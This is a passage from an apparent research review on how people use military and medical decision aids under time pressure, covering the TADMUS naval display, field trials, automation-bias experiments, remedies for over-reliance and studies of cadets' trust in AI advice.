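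## Aids that organise information and leave the answer to the human

The US Navy also tried to prevent such errors by changing what officers saw on their screens. Researchers in the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme built a prototype display for the two people who decide whether a ship fires, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. The display arranged data the ship already had to suit the way experienced officers recognise a situation. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the design and a test with expert crews.

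### What the naval display showed

One module, the track profile, plotted a contact's altitude against its distance from the ship. Earlier positions stayed on the plot, so a climb or a dive appeared as a sloping line, and an officer no longer had to remember an old altitude and compare it with the current one. The plot also marked where the contact could hit the ship and where the ship could hit the contact. On the Vincennes, such a plot would have shown at a glance that the airliner was climbing.

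The response manager, below the profile, was a timed list of the actions that the ship's orders required. Each action, such as sending a warning or starting to jam, had a bar on a distance scale showing the earliest and latest points at which it would work. A pointer moved along the scale as the contact came closer, and colours distinguished completed actions from those still to do. The designers built this module to reduce omissions, which made up most of the errors in their baseline experiment.

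A third module ranked contacts by urgency and listed the next action due for each. A revised version showed the ranking as a row of buttons, with the most urgent contact on the left. Their order changed with the situation, so that an officer absorbed in one aircraft might notice another.

The part of the display called the basis for assessment listed the evidence for and against the display's assessment of a contact, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, an officer treating an aircraft as a threat might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, expected this to make officers less likely to cling to an early explanation.

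This module suits the diagnostic variant of the recognition-primed decision, but its designers fixed the possible conclusions in advance, and each piece of data pointed to one of them. If the ship could not read a friendly jet's transponder, as happened on the Gettysburg, the jet might look like a threat unless the designers had listed "our identification equipment is working" among the assumptions.

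### Why the designers did not automate the decision

Morrison and colleagues wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so they decided the display should not filter the data or process them heavily. Hutchins and colleagues justify this by contrasting a "command" display, which tells the user what to do without showing why, with a "status" display, which shows the situation and the reasons. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to work backwards from the instruction to the evidence before firing, because a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Officers who had tried earlier versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

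This reasoning matches the fireground researchers' prediction that aids that support awareness would help more than aids that offer options. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of aid directly in a targeting simulation and in emergency medicine.

### The test with eight crews

Eight expert teams each worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with only their usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order between teams. Each mission presented many contacts in a short time, and many were hard to interpret.

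At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. There was no difference at the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

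The number of contacts that teams warned or illuminated with radar did not change. Several of the experts who advised the researchers argued that a commander with a good picture of the situation might rightly hold back from such provocative steps. They may be right, but by that reasoning an unchanged number, or even a lower one, could count in the display's favour.

The teams also talked less. Morrison and colleagues say in their summary that teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the statistical test they report is for messages that passed on sensor data. Clarifications made up about 20 per cent of all messages. With the prototype, clarifications about speed, altitude and radar emissions became less common, while those about ambiguous orders became slightly but not significantly more common. The researchers noticed that officers using the prototype referred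 to contacts more precisely, which may have prompted teammates to ask which contact an unclear order referred to. Crews had often confused track numbers in earlier sessions, so the extra questions were probably worth the time.

The statistics deserve some caution. The fall in sensor-data messages had a *t* value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just above the usual threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 observations, but there were only eight teams, and observations from the same team are not independent. With one observation per team, the threshold would be about 2.36.

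The display received its data directly from the simulator, which is a more serious limit for anyone planning to use one at sea. Hutchins and colleagues note that on a real ship the data would come from sensors. The contacts in the test were ambiguous, but the experiment was not designed to test what officers do when a data link drops out or a position is several minutes old. It therefore measured how much the display helps when it is working, but not how often officers rely on it too much when its data are missing or out of date.

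### Which modules the officers used

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the prototype, and in 66 per cent of the checks they were. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They mostly used the track profile, the response manager and a panel that summarised the selected contact. The researchers could not measure how much each module contributed to the results.

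One module compared a contact's measurements with typical values for threats and non-threats, and showed each match or mismatch as a coloured square. The designers meant it to support feature matching, the most common way naval officers assess a contact. The officers did not much like it or use it as intended, although they did use it to look up a contact's radar emissions without asking a colleague. The designers dropped the module from the next version. The officers seem to have preferred seeing the contact's behaviour and doing the matching themselves, which fits the theory behind the display better than the module did.

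Officers found the "basis for assessment" module most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. It was also the module they rated highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, so a crew in a hurry may neglect the part of the display most likely to prevent a mistake like the one on the Vincennes.

A later experiment combined the display with training. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to give eight six-person teams both the display and the training, and eight teams neither. They also planned to give five teams the display alone, mainly to refine the procedure. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2013), in *Application Of Cognitive Load Theory To Develop A Measure*, compared the teams that had both with the control teams on team cognitive efficiency, a team's standardised performance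 minus its members' standardised workload. The aided teams had positive scores and the control teams negative ones. But the aided teams also had more than five hours of extra training, so this comparison cannot show how much the display contributed.

### When more information did not help

The naval prototype rearranged information officers already had. In two experiments, US Army and university researchers found that giving people more information does not always help. In the first, 24 civilian employees of an army laboratory sent units to capture targets hidden on a grid. They received one, five or nine text reports about each target. Half the reports were right, and the rest were off by one square. Two reports could therefore be enough to locate a target. If one put it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

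Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five than with one, so the extra reports contained useful information that participants did not benefit from. Participants may have been unable to combine the reports in time, or may have acted on the first and ignored the rest.

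In the second experiment, 28 pairs of university volunteers shared the work, one reading reports and the other moving units. One source of reports was 90 per cent accurate and the other 10 per cent. Pairs took 13.2 seconds per target when the screen did not show how reliable each source was, 11.2 seconds when it labelled the sources correctly, and 17.0 seconds when it swapped the labels. Only the slowdown from the swapped labels was statistically significant.

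Some pairs could also see all of each other's information. They were no faster than the others, and they reported lower situation awareness (3.04 against 3.32 out of 4) and less trust in their partners. These are self-ratings, so the extra information may have lowered people's confidence without reducing what they knew. In some pairs, the person moving the units sometimes acted before their partner had marked a location. Rounds tended to be slow when the timing between partners varied widely.

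### The British digital planning trial

The British Army ran a three-week field trial of software meant to replace paper maps, plastic overlays and stick-on markers. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2009) sent six observers into the brigade and battlegroup headquarters, and concluded in *Decisions, decisions….and even more decisions* that the system had made decisions harder, slower and more prone to error.

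During planning, staff could not see towns, rivers and roads on the screen in enough detail to judge the ground, and awkward tools made their assessments take far longer than usual. They usually went back to paper. During the simulated battles, voice radio had priority over position data on a network with limited capacity, so positions on the digital map were often up to 20 minutes out of date.

Once, the map showed an anti-tank missile group ahead of the reconnaissance troops it should have been following. The chief of staff suggested ordering it back. After a debate with the operations officer and a radio call to the group, he decided that the map was wrong and the group was where it should be. The operations officer then found a second icon for the same group and had to work out which was correct.

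Staff who distrust a display therefore have to check its data, just as they would check advice. Salmon and colleagues found that using the system gave staff extra decisions to make about it, such as whether it could do a task, why it was behaving oddly and whom to call about a doubtful position. Most of the same researchers analysed more than 3,000 communications in a live headquarters study (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2010, *From the 6 Ps of planning to the 4 Ds of digitization*). They found that voice radio, which bypassed the digital interface, was better for turning raw data into something more useful.

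The trial had no matched group working on paper, and the staff were new to the software. Practice might have solved some of the problems, but it could not have made late positions current. The British system and the naval prototype are both information aids, but the prototype had clean data and a design based on the officers' own decisions, while the British system had neither. The contrast suggests that an information aid helps only if its data arrive on time and its layout suits the task, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to show how much each condition matters.

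### Alerts and cues in recent trials

Newer systems often tell people when something needs their attention. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) studied 28 US soldiers, in two teams, who operated crewed and robotic combat vehicles in ten simulated missions. In half the missions, software alerted the soldiers when it might help to switch tasks or call a set manoeuvre, and let them pass tasks to one another.

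With the software, team cognitive efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in one team but only from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other, whose members knew each other better. Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to speed up command decisions. The researchers measured performance by mission time, so a higher efficiency score could mean a faster mission, a lighter workload or both. The score cannot show whether the soldiers made more mistakes.

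The US Air Force makes a stronger claim for software that helps air battle managers spot what requires action. ExecutiveGov quotes the colonel who led a two-week trial in Las Vegas as saying this support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". He was speaking for the team that ran the trial, and the claim about quality needs separate evidence for cases where the software highlights the wrong thing.

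Users' own impressions may not provide that evidence. In a naval simulator study of decision aids, Yu, a South Korean naval officer, found signs that novices may not notice when their performance worsens or their workload rises. Yu recommends spoken aids for novices whose task is already visually demanding. Spoken alerts leave the eyes free, but they are hard to ignore even when they are wrong, as with the shouted reports aboard the Vincennes that an aircraft was descending.

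### When a summary becomes a recommendation

The naval designers said that their display did not filter information, but it labelled each contact as a threat or a non-threat and ranked the contacts by priority. The tested version listed only ten contacts. Hutchins and colleagues themselves call the ranking a recommendation when they explain how an officer might question it. After the test, officers asked for the power to override the display's priorities and threat assessments, which suggests that they did not see these as plain data.

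Whether an aid informs or recommends therefore depends on the decision in question. A ranked list does not recommend whether to fire, but it does suggest which contact to examine next. If the program that combined reports in the army experiment marked C8 on the map, the mark would also suggest where the player should send a unit. An AI-written summary goes further because the AI chooses which reports to mention and how much weight to give each.

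Suppose an officer who reads every report in the time available finds the decisive one in 80 per cent of cases, and notices it 98 per cent of the time when a short summary includes it. An officer who reads only the summary does better only if

share of decisive reports that the summary includes > 0.80 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.82

A summary that includes 95 per cent of them would raise the officer's success rate to 93 per cent, while one that includes 70 per cent would save just as much reading time but lower the rate to 69 per cent.

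Omissions are also harder to catch than wrong labels, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. The naval prototype let officers call up the raw data for any contact, which helps those with the time and a reason to do so. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe the situation first. They were less likely to accept a suggestion blindly when they had enough time afterwards to consider it. If summaries have the same effect, the danger is greatest for someone who reads the summary before looking at anything else and then has to act at once. Researchers could measure this danger by leaving decisive reports out of the summary and counting how often people find them anyway.

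## Aids that recommend an answer

A recommendation, unlike a summary, gives people an answer to start from. They may check it against the evidence before they accept or override it. Under a deadline, this check is usually the first step they skip.

### Early comparisons with information aids

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman reported an experiment in which 18 people ran a targeting simulation with different kinds of automated help. Reliable automation cut their decision times. When the more reliable aids failed, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with information alone, probably because people who receive only information still have to look at the data to choose.

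A 2014 meta-analysis combined that experiment with 17 others. It ranked the aids in each experiment by how much of the work they took over, then calculated how closely performance followed that ranking. A score of 1 means performance always improved as the automation did more, and −1 means it always got worse. The average score was 0.51 for routine work with a functioning aid and −0.34 after the aid had broken down. For the six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that also select an action, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90.

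The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments. It is also a correlation between rankings, which shows the direction of a change but not its size. Breakdowns are also easier to notice than bad advice. An officer whose screen goes blank knows to take over, but one whose screen labels a friendly jet "hostile" may not. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. That measure also worsened as automation increased, but the correlation was weaker (−0.29).

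Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a good reason not to base a design rule for warships on the correlations. But it doesn't explain why people follow bad advice, which later experiments have examined more closely.

### Advice before or after a first answer

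*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, reports two online experiments in which people played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a workable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The researchers fixed the AI's average score at 0.70. They created time pressure with on-screen clocks. One clock counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien and then turned red, but people could continue after that.

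Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice along with the puzzle, and the rest had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. The table shows the results under time pressure.

| Under time pressure | No AI | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: seconds per puzzle | 41 | 39 | 56 |
| Experiment 1: score | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 1: over-reliance rate | – | 56% | 42% |
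| Experiment 2: seconds per puzzle | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Experiment 2: score | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Experiment 2: over-reliance rate | – | 59% | 44% |

In the second experiment, the clocks raised the over-reliance rate for advice shown first from 41 to 59 per cent. In the first experiment, the rate rose only from 51 to 56 per cent, which could be chance. Each of the 316 people in the second experiment worked under only one condition. The 159 people in the first alternated between shifts with and without clocks, and once they had worked against a clock, they stayed fast after it disappeared. If crews behave the same way, habits they form in fast drills could carry over to a quiet watch, when they have time to check.

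Although time pressure made people less critical, the AI's advice limited their loss of accuracy. In the second experiment, time pressure cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 among people with no AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 among those who saw advice first. The AI was accurate enough relative to hurried people working alone to be well past the break-even point. The scoring also reduced the penalty for accepting the AI's inferior answers, because half of them were workable medicines that earned half marks, whereas an officer who accepts a wrong identification gets no partial credit.

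Swaroop's team attribute over-reliance to anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, but stop too soon when time is short. This resembles the shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model, which predicted that hurried people would accept more bad advice.

Anchoring may also explain why other experiments seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start and found that they moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed people advice after they had given a first answer and found that those with less time to reconsider usually followed it less. In both cases, haste seems to have kept people close to whichever answer came first. Swaroop's results fit this explanation less well, since time pressure slightly raised over-reliance in the groups that gave their own answer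 first.

People who accepted many of the AI's inferior answers in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. The half of participants who relied on the AI least scored higher than both the AI alone and people without it, while the other half generally did no better than the AI alone. Sorting people by their mistakes will always produce some gap in scores, but much the same pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people on the first half of the session and scored them on the second. Personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who would over-rely on the AI, so a navy would probably have to watch its officers use the aid to find out.

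### Doctors against a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants worked alone first, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

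The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the AI as

weight on advice = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, and so has given it a weight of 0.5. The mean weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. More experienced people gave the AI less weight.

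The pathologists may have been sensible to rely more on the AI when hurried. When they worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without a countdown and 12.2 with one. A person whose own estimate has become less reliable should give more weight to another estimate. Some of the measured change in the pathologists' estimates may have had nothing to do with the AI, because nobody repeated the task without it to measure how much two estimates of the same image normally differ.

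One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. In 67 of 560 aided judgments, people moved their estimate across that threshold in the direction of the AI's estimate. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgments but made 38 right ones wrong, so they did more harm than good, even though the AI made the average error smaller.

These harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. They were an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

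*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information with recommendations in emergency medicine. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers listened to reports on 12 injured children. The reports came from real cases and lasted about a minute and a half. Participants had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

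In some cases they had no aid. In others, a simulated AI display gathered the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also gave recommendations when the report ended, and three-quarters of these were correct.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no aid. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two aids could also be due to chance, so these results don't show that adding recommendations helped. Neither aid changed how long people took.

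Another reason for caution is that part of the advantage in the recommendation condition probably came from chance or from differences between the cases. In about a third of the decisions with recommendations, participants had moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. The two displays were identical until the report ended, yet among the final answers chosen while it was still running, 64 per cent were right in the recommendation condition and 55 per cent with information alone.

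When the advice arrived in time, it had less influence than the research on automation bias might suggest. Participants changed 15 of the 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation contradicted, and two of the 31 right answers that a wrong one contradicted. Advice that came after participants had answered therefore did little harm, but it corrected fewer than a quarter of the mistakes it could have. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they did not know how the system had been trained. One surgical resident expected juniors to find it harder to go against the AI.

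Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that recommendations made people faster and more accurate in a simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, though the researchers had expected it to help more without one. The evidence therefore does not support simply preferring information over recommendations. These results do not show how soldiers respond to advice, which other researchers have studied with West Point cadets.

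### Why people skip the check

Skipping the check can be sensible even for a person who would do better alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who gains γ from a right answer, loses β from a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer alone. That person does best to accept the advice when

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − λ ÷ (γ + β)

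If an officer would be right 85 per cent of the time alone, the effort counts as 1 unit, and the gain and loss add up to 10, the officer does best to accept an aid that is right only 75 per cent of the time. A deadline increases λ, because time spent on one contact is no longer available for the next. Higher stakes increase γ and β, so the formula predicts that people will defer less to the aid.

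Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. Fifty-two people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in pictures of cartoon creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was life-threatening, and its members could earn a £4.50 bonus that shrank if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The other group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn £1.50, with a threshold of 75 per cent. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, but they accepted more of its wrong answers and were no more accurate.

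The experiment was small, and both groups rated the task as about equally important, so the life-threatening label may have had little effect. The stricter target might have mattered more by making people doubt what they saw. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will check carefully because lives are at stake, since some may spend the extra time and still defer to the machine.

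Explanations can make an AI's answer more convincing, even though they are meant to make it easier to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30 per cent were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who also saw a persuasive explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

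The explanations also took more time than the recorded response times show, because they appeared word by word and the researchers started timing only when the text was complete. An officer waiting for an explanation would lose that time too.

### Why a better aid's errors are harder to catch

As an aid improves, each check becomes less likely to find a mistake. Suppose a proper check takes 50 seconds. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, an officer who checks everything spends about four minutes per mistake. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the officer spends about 83 minutes per mistake. An officer who almost never finds a mistake has good reason to look less carefully, and gets little practice at recognising one. The mistakes that remain may also be the most plausible ones.

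*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides evidence from an experiment designed for another purpose. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these labels meant it was right 90 and 60 per cent of the time. These students in effect had a good aid for half of the missions and a poor one for the rest.

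| | Highly confident advice | Somewhat confident advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | 36% | 26% |
| Accepted mistakes per 100 recommendations | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

The more reliable advice led the students to accept about a third as many mistakes and to decide faster, but when the advice was wrong, they were more likely to follow it. This trade-off is worthwhile as long as the advice stays as reliable as people believe. If jamming made the "highly confident" advice wrong 40 per cent of the time and the students went on accepting 36 per cent of its mistakes, they would accept 14.4 mistakes per 100 recommendations, more than with the advice they had learned to doubt.

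Showing people how the aid reached its answer does not necessarily solve this. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gegoff's group in which people knew how reliable the aid was before each block of trials. Seeing its reasoning helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but they still tended to accept mistakes from the more reliable one. The researchers suggest that people may not have looked at the reasoning closely enough.

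### What the remedies cost in time

Designers have tried several methods to make people use advice more carefully. Under a deadline, a method has to improve accuracy enough to justify the time it takes. The table compares four that researchers have measured.

| Remedy | Study | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer before the advice | Swaroop and colleagues, under time pressure | 14 to 17 seconds longer per puzzle | Score 0.02 to 0.03 higher, which could be chance |
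| Showing the aid's confidence | Tatasciore and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Showing the aid's reasoning | Tatasciore and colleagues | 1 second shorter per mission | Right advice accepted more often (about 91% against 86%), wrong advice about as often |
| Bonus for independent answers when the AI is unsure | Holstein and colleagues | 7% fewer images completed in five minutes | 1 percentage point higher |

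Asking for the person's own answer first reduced over-reliance the most, by 14 or 15 percentage points, but made decisions take a third to almost a half longer. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because people who commit to an answer also resist good advice, as the emergency providers did. The delay could still be worthwhile where one kind of mistake is much worse than another. An officer with two minutes might well spend 15 seconds on an independent judgment before firing at an aircraft, but one with 20 seconds probably cannot.

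The delay from asking people to answer first also depends on when the AI's answer is ready. In the alien puzzles, the AI could answer at once, so asking people to go first delayed its advice. In the emergency cases, the recommendation came only after the full report, and most people had formed a view by then. Answering first added no measurable delay because they would have had to wait anyway. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that earlier advice might stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but would rest on less information and so might be wrong more often.

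Showing the aid's confidence didn't slow the students down. They were more willing to reject its advice when confidence was low, but they rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the effects cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft saw similar information. It made them less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, even if it was right. The usefulness of a confidence label also depends on whether the system reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it reports high confidence in a wrong answer, it will discourage people from checking that answer when a check is most needed.

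Showing the aid's reasoning has the best record on speed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that it usually improves people's use of advice and seldom slows them down, although some studies have found that it didn't help or that it made people agree with wrong advice more often. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the whole benefit came from people accepting correct advice more often. Showing the reasoning is therefore useful for reducing algorithm aversion but is a weak defence against automation bias.

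When time is limited, a bonus can raise accuracy but reduce the number of right answers. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. With ordinary payment for right answers, people completed an average of 25.4 images at 64.3 per cent accuracy, or about 16.3 right answers. With a bonus for independent answers when the AI was unsure, they completed 23.6 images at 65.3 per cent accuracy, or about 15.4 right answers.

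The targeted bonus did raise accuracy, from 50 to 57 per cent, on the images that people usually judged better than the AI. It would therefore suit work where those cases matter most and a slower pace is acceptable. A flat bonus for every correct independent answer lowered accuracy to 63.2 per cent. Some people chose to "solve" an image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the money. A navy that counted overrides as proof of careful checking might encourage similar behaviour.

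Selective advice is meant to take up people's time only where it helps. Swaroop and colleagues studied people who had received a random mixture of no advice, advice before answering and advice after answering. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people prone to over-reliance scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. Answering first took the others longer and did not significantly improve their accuracy. On easy puzzles, seeing the advice first saved the over-reliant group time without lowering their accuracy.

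A system could use this pattern by giving immediate advice in easy cases and asking over-reliant people to answer first in hard ones. The gain of 15 percentage points is much larger than any in the table, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers did not test such a system. Across everyone who received the mixture under time pressure, puzzles took 66 seconds when people answered first and 43 seconds when they saw advice first.

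The system would also have to identify which cases are hard. If it classified a difficult contact as easy, the officer would get the wrong answer immediately, with no prompt to think first. Even if it classified contacts correctly, the hardest ones may leave the least time, so the rule could delay an officer when delay is most dangerous.

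## How military users treat a machine's advice

Most of the experiments on aids that recommend a decision tested students, online volunteers or clinicians. Soldiers might follow a machine more readily, because they have to act fast and often depend on their equipment, or less readily, because they know the task better and have learned where the equipment fails. Researchers have looked for both tendencies in cadets and serving officers, though mostly with surveys and simulations.

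### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds per image. The last five were harder, and in some of them the researchers hid one of the three features completely.

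After giving a first answer, the cadets usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The label also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained on such images or as still in testing. The cadets could then keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

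The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was labelled as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still in testing. Whether the label said AI or human made no significant difference to them. The civilians hardly responded to either part of the label.

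The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier images with AI advice, because people could check that advice against a guide to the three features.

| Easier images with AI advice | Base | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | All trials (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, adjusted for differences between the groups | Trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
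| Kept their answer after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | All trials (516 and 1,592) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows both measure how often people followed wrong advice. The percentages in the second row are about twice as high because they include only the trials in which the AI was wrong. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

The third row is a poor measure of aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But its totals are about as large as the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they must include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone whose first answer was right, and who kept it after the AI agreed, would count as averse. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed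 an answer would score about 50 per cent for aversion.

A rough calculation suggests that the cadets were also better at accepting good advice. If the AI was right in half of these trials and first answers were as accurate as during practice, the cadets would have accepted about half of the corrections they needed, and the civilians about a fifth. These shares are uncertain because the time limits probably made first answers less accurate, but the reported tie in aversion is not good evidence that the groups were alike.

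### Why the cadets may have done better

In practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so many of the civilians may never have learned the task. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets' lower rate of automation bias might therefore reflect skill at identifying aircraft more than a better attitude to machines.

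After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61 per cent lower. This makes skill less likely to be the whole explanation. But a practice score based on five images is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

The researchers also describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told about testing. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so an extensively tested adviser was right no more often than one still in testing. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done best to ignore both. This design favours people who seldom change their minds, and it cannot show whether they would rely on a good aid as much as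 they should. A test of calibration would need some aids that were better than others.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because background in AI did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in that 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and the cadets took the test three years later, when more people had used AI tools. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a fair reply about skill at the task, but people's reactions to advice labelled "AI" could still have changed over those three years.

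An earlier study of the general public, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), gives somewhat more support to the idea that knowledge of AI matters. The researchers gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, the sample from which the 702 civilians later came. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

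If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more, and further training could then make them careful. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more knowledge may have differed in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study is weak evidence about real experts. An academy could test the training explanation more directly by giving an AI course to randomly chosen cadets and comparing them with classmates who had not yet taken it.

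Even a proven benefit from training might not carry over to a ship or a headquarters. The cadets had no lives at stake and earned 0.1 per cent of the points in a course for taking part. Most had little or no experience of command. They also answered before seeing the advice, which reduced over-reliance in the experiments on civilians, so the 8.3 per cent figure may be too low for an officer who sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues do not report whether people followed wrong advice more often with 7 seconds than with 10, so their results do not show how a shorter deadline changes reliance. The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, since it did not test whether people miss aircraft that the machine fails to flag.

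### Advice that people cannot check

People followed wrong advice much more often in a simulation of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each. Each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could mean the suffering and death of children.

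The robot disagreed with people's first answers in half of the trials. When it did, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about killing 61.9 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Almost everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell to about 63 per cent.

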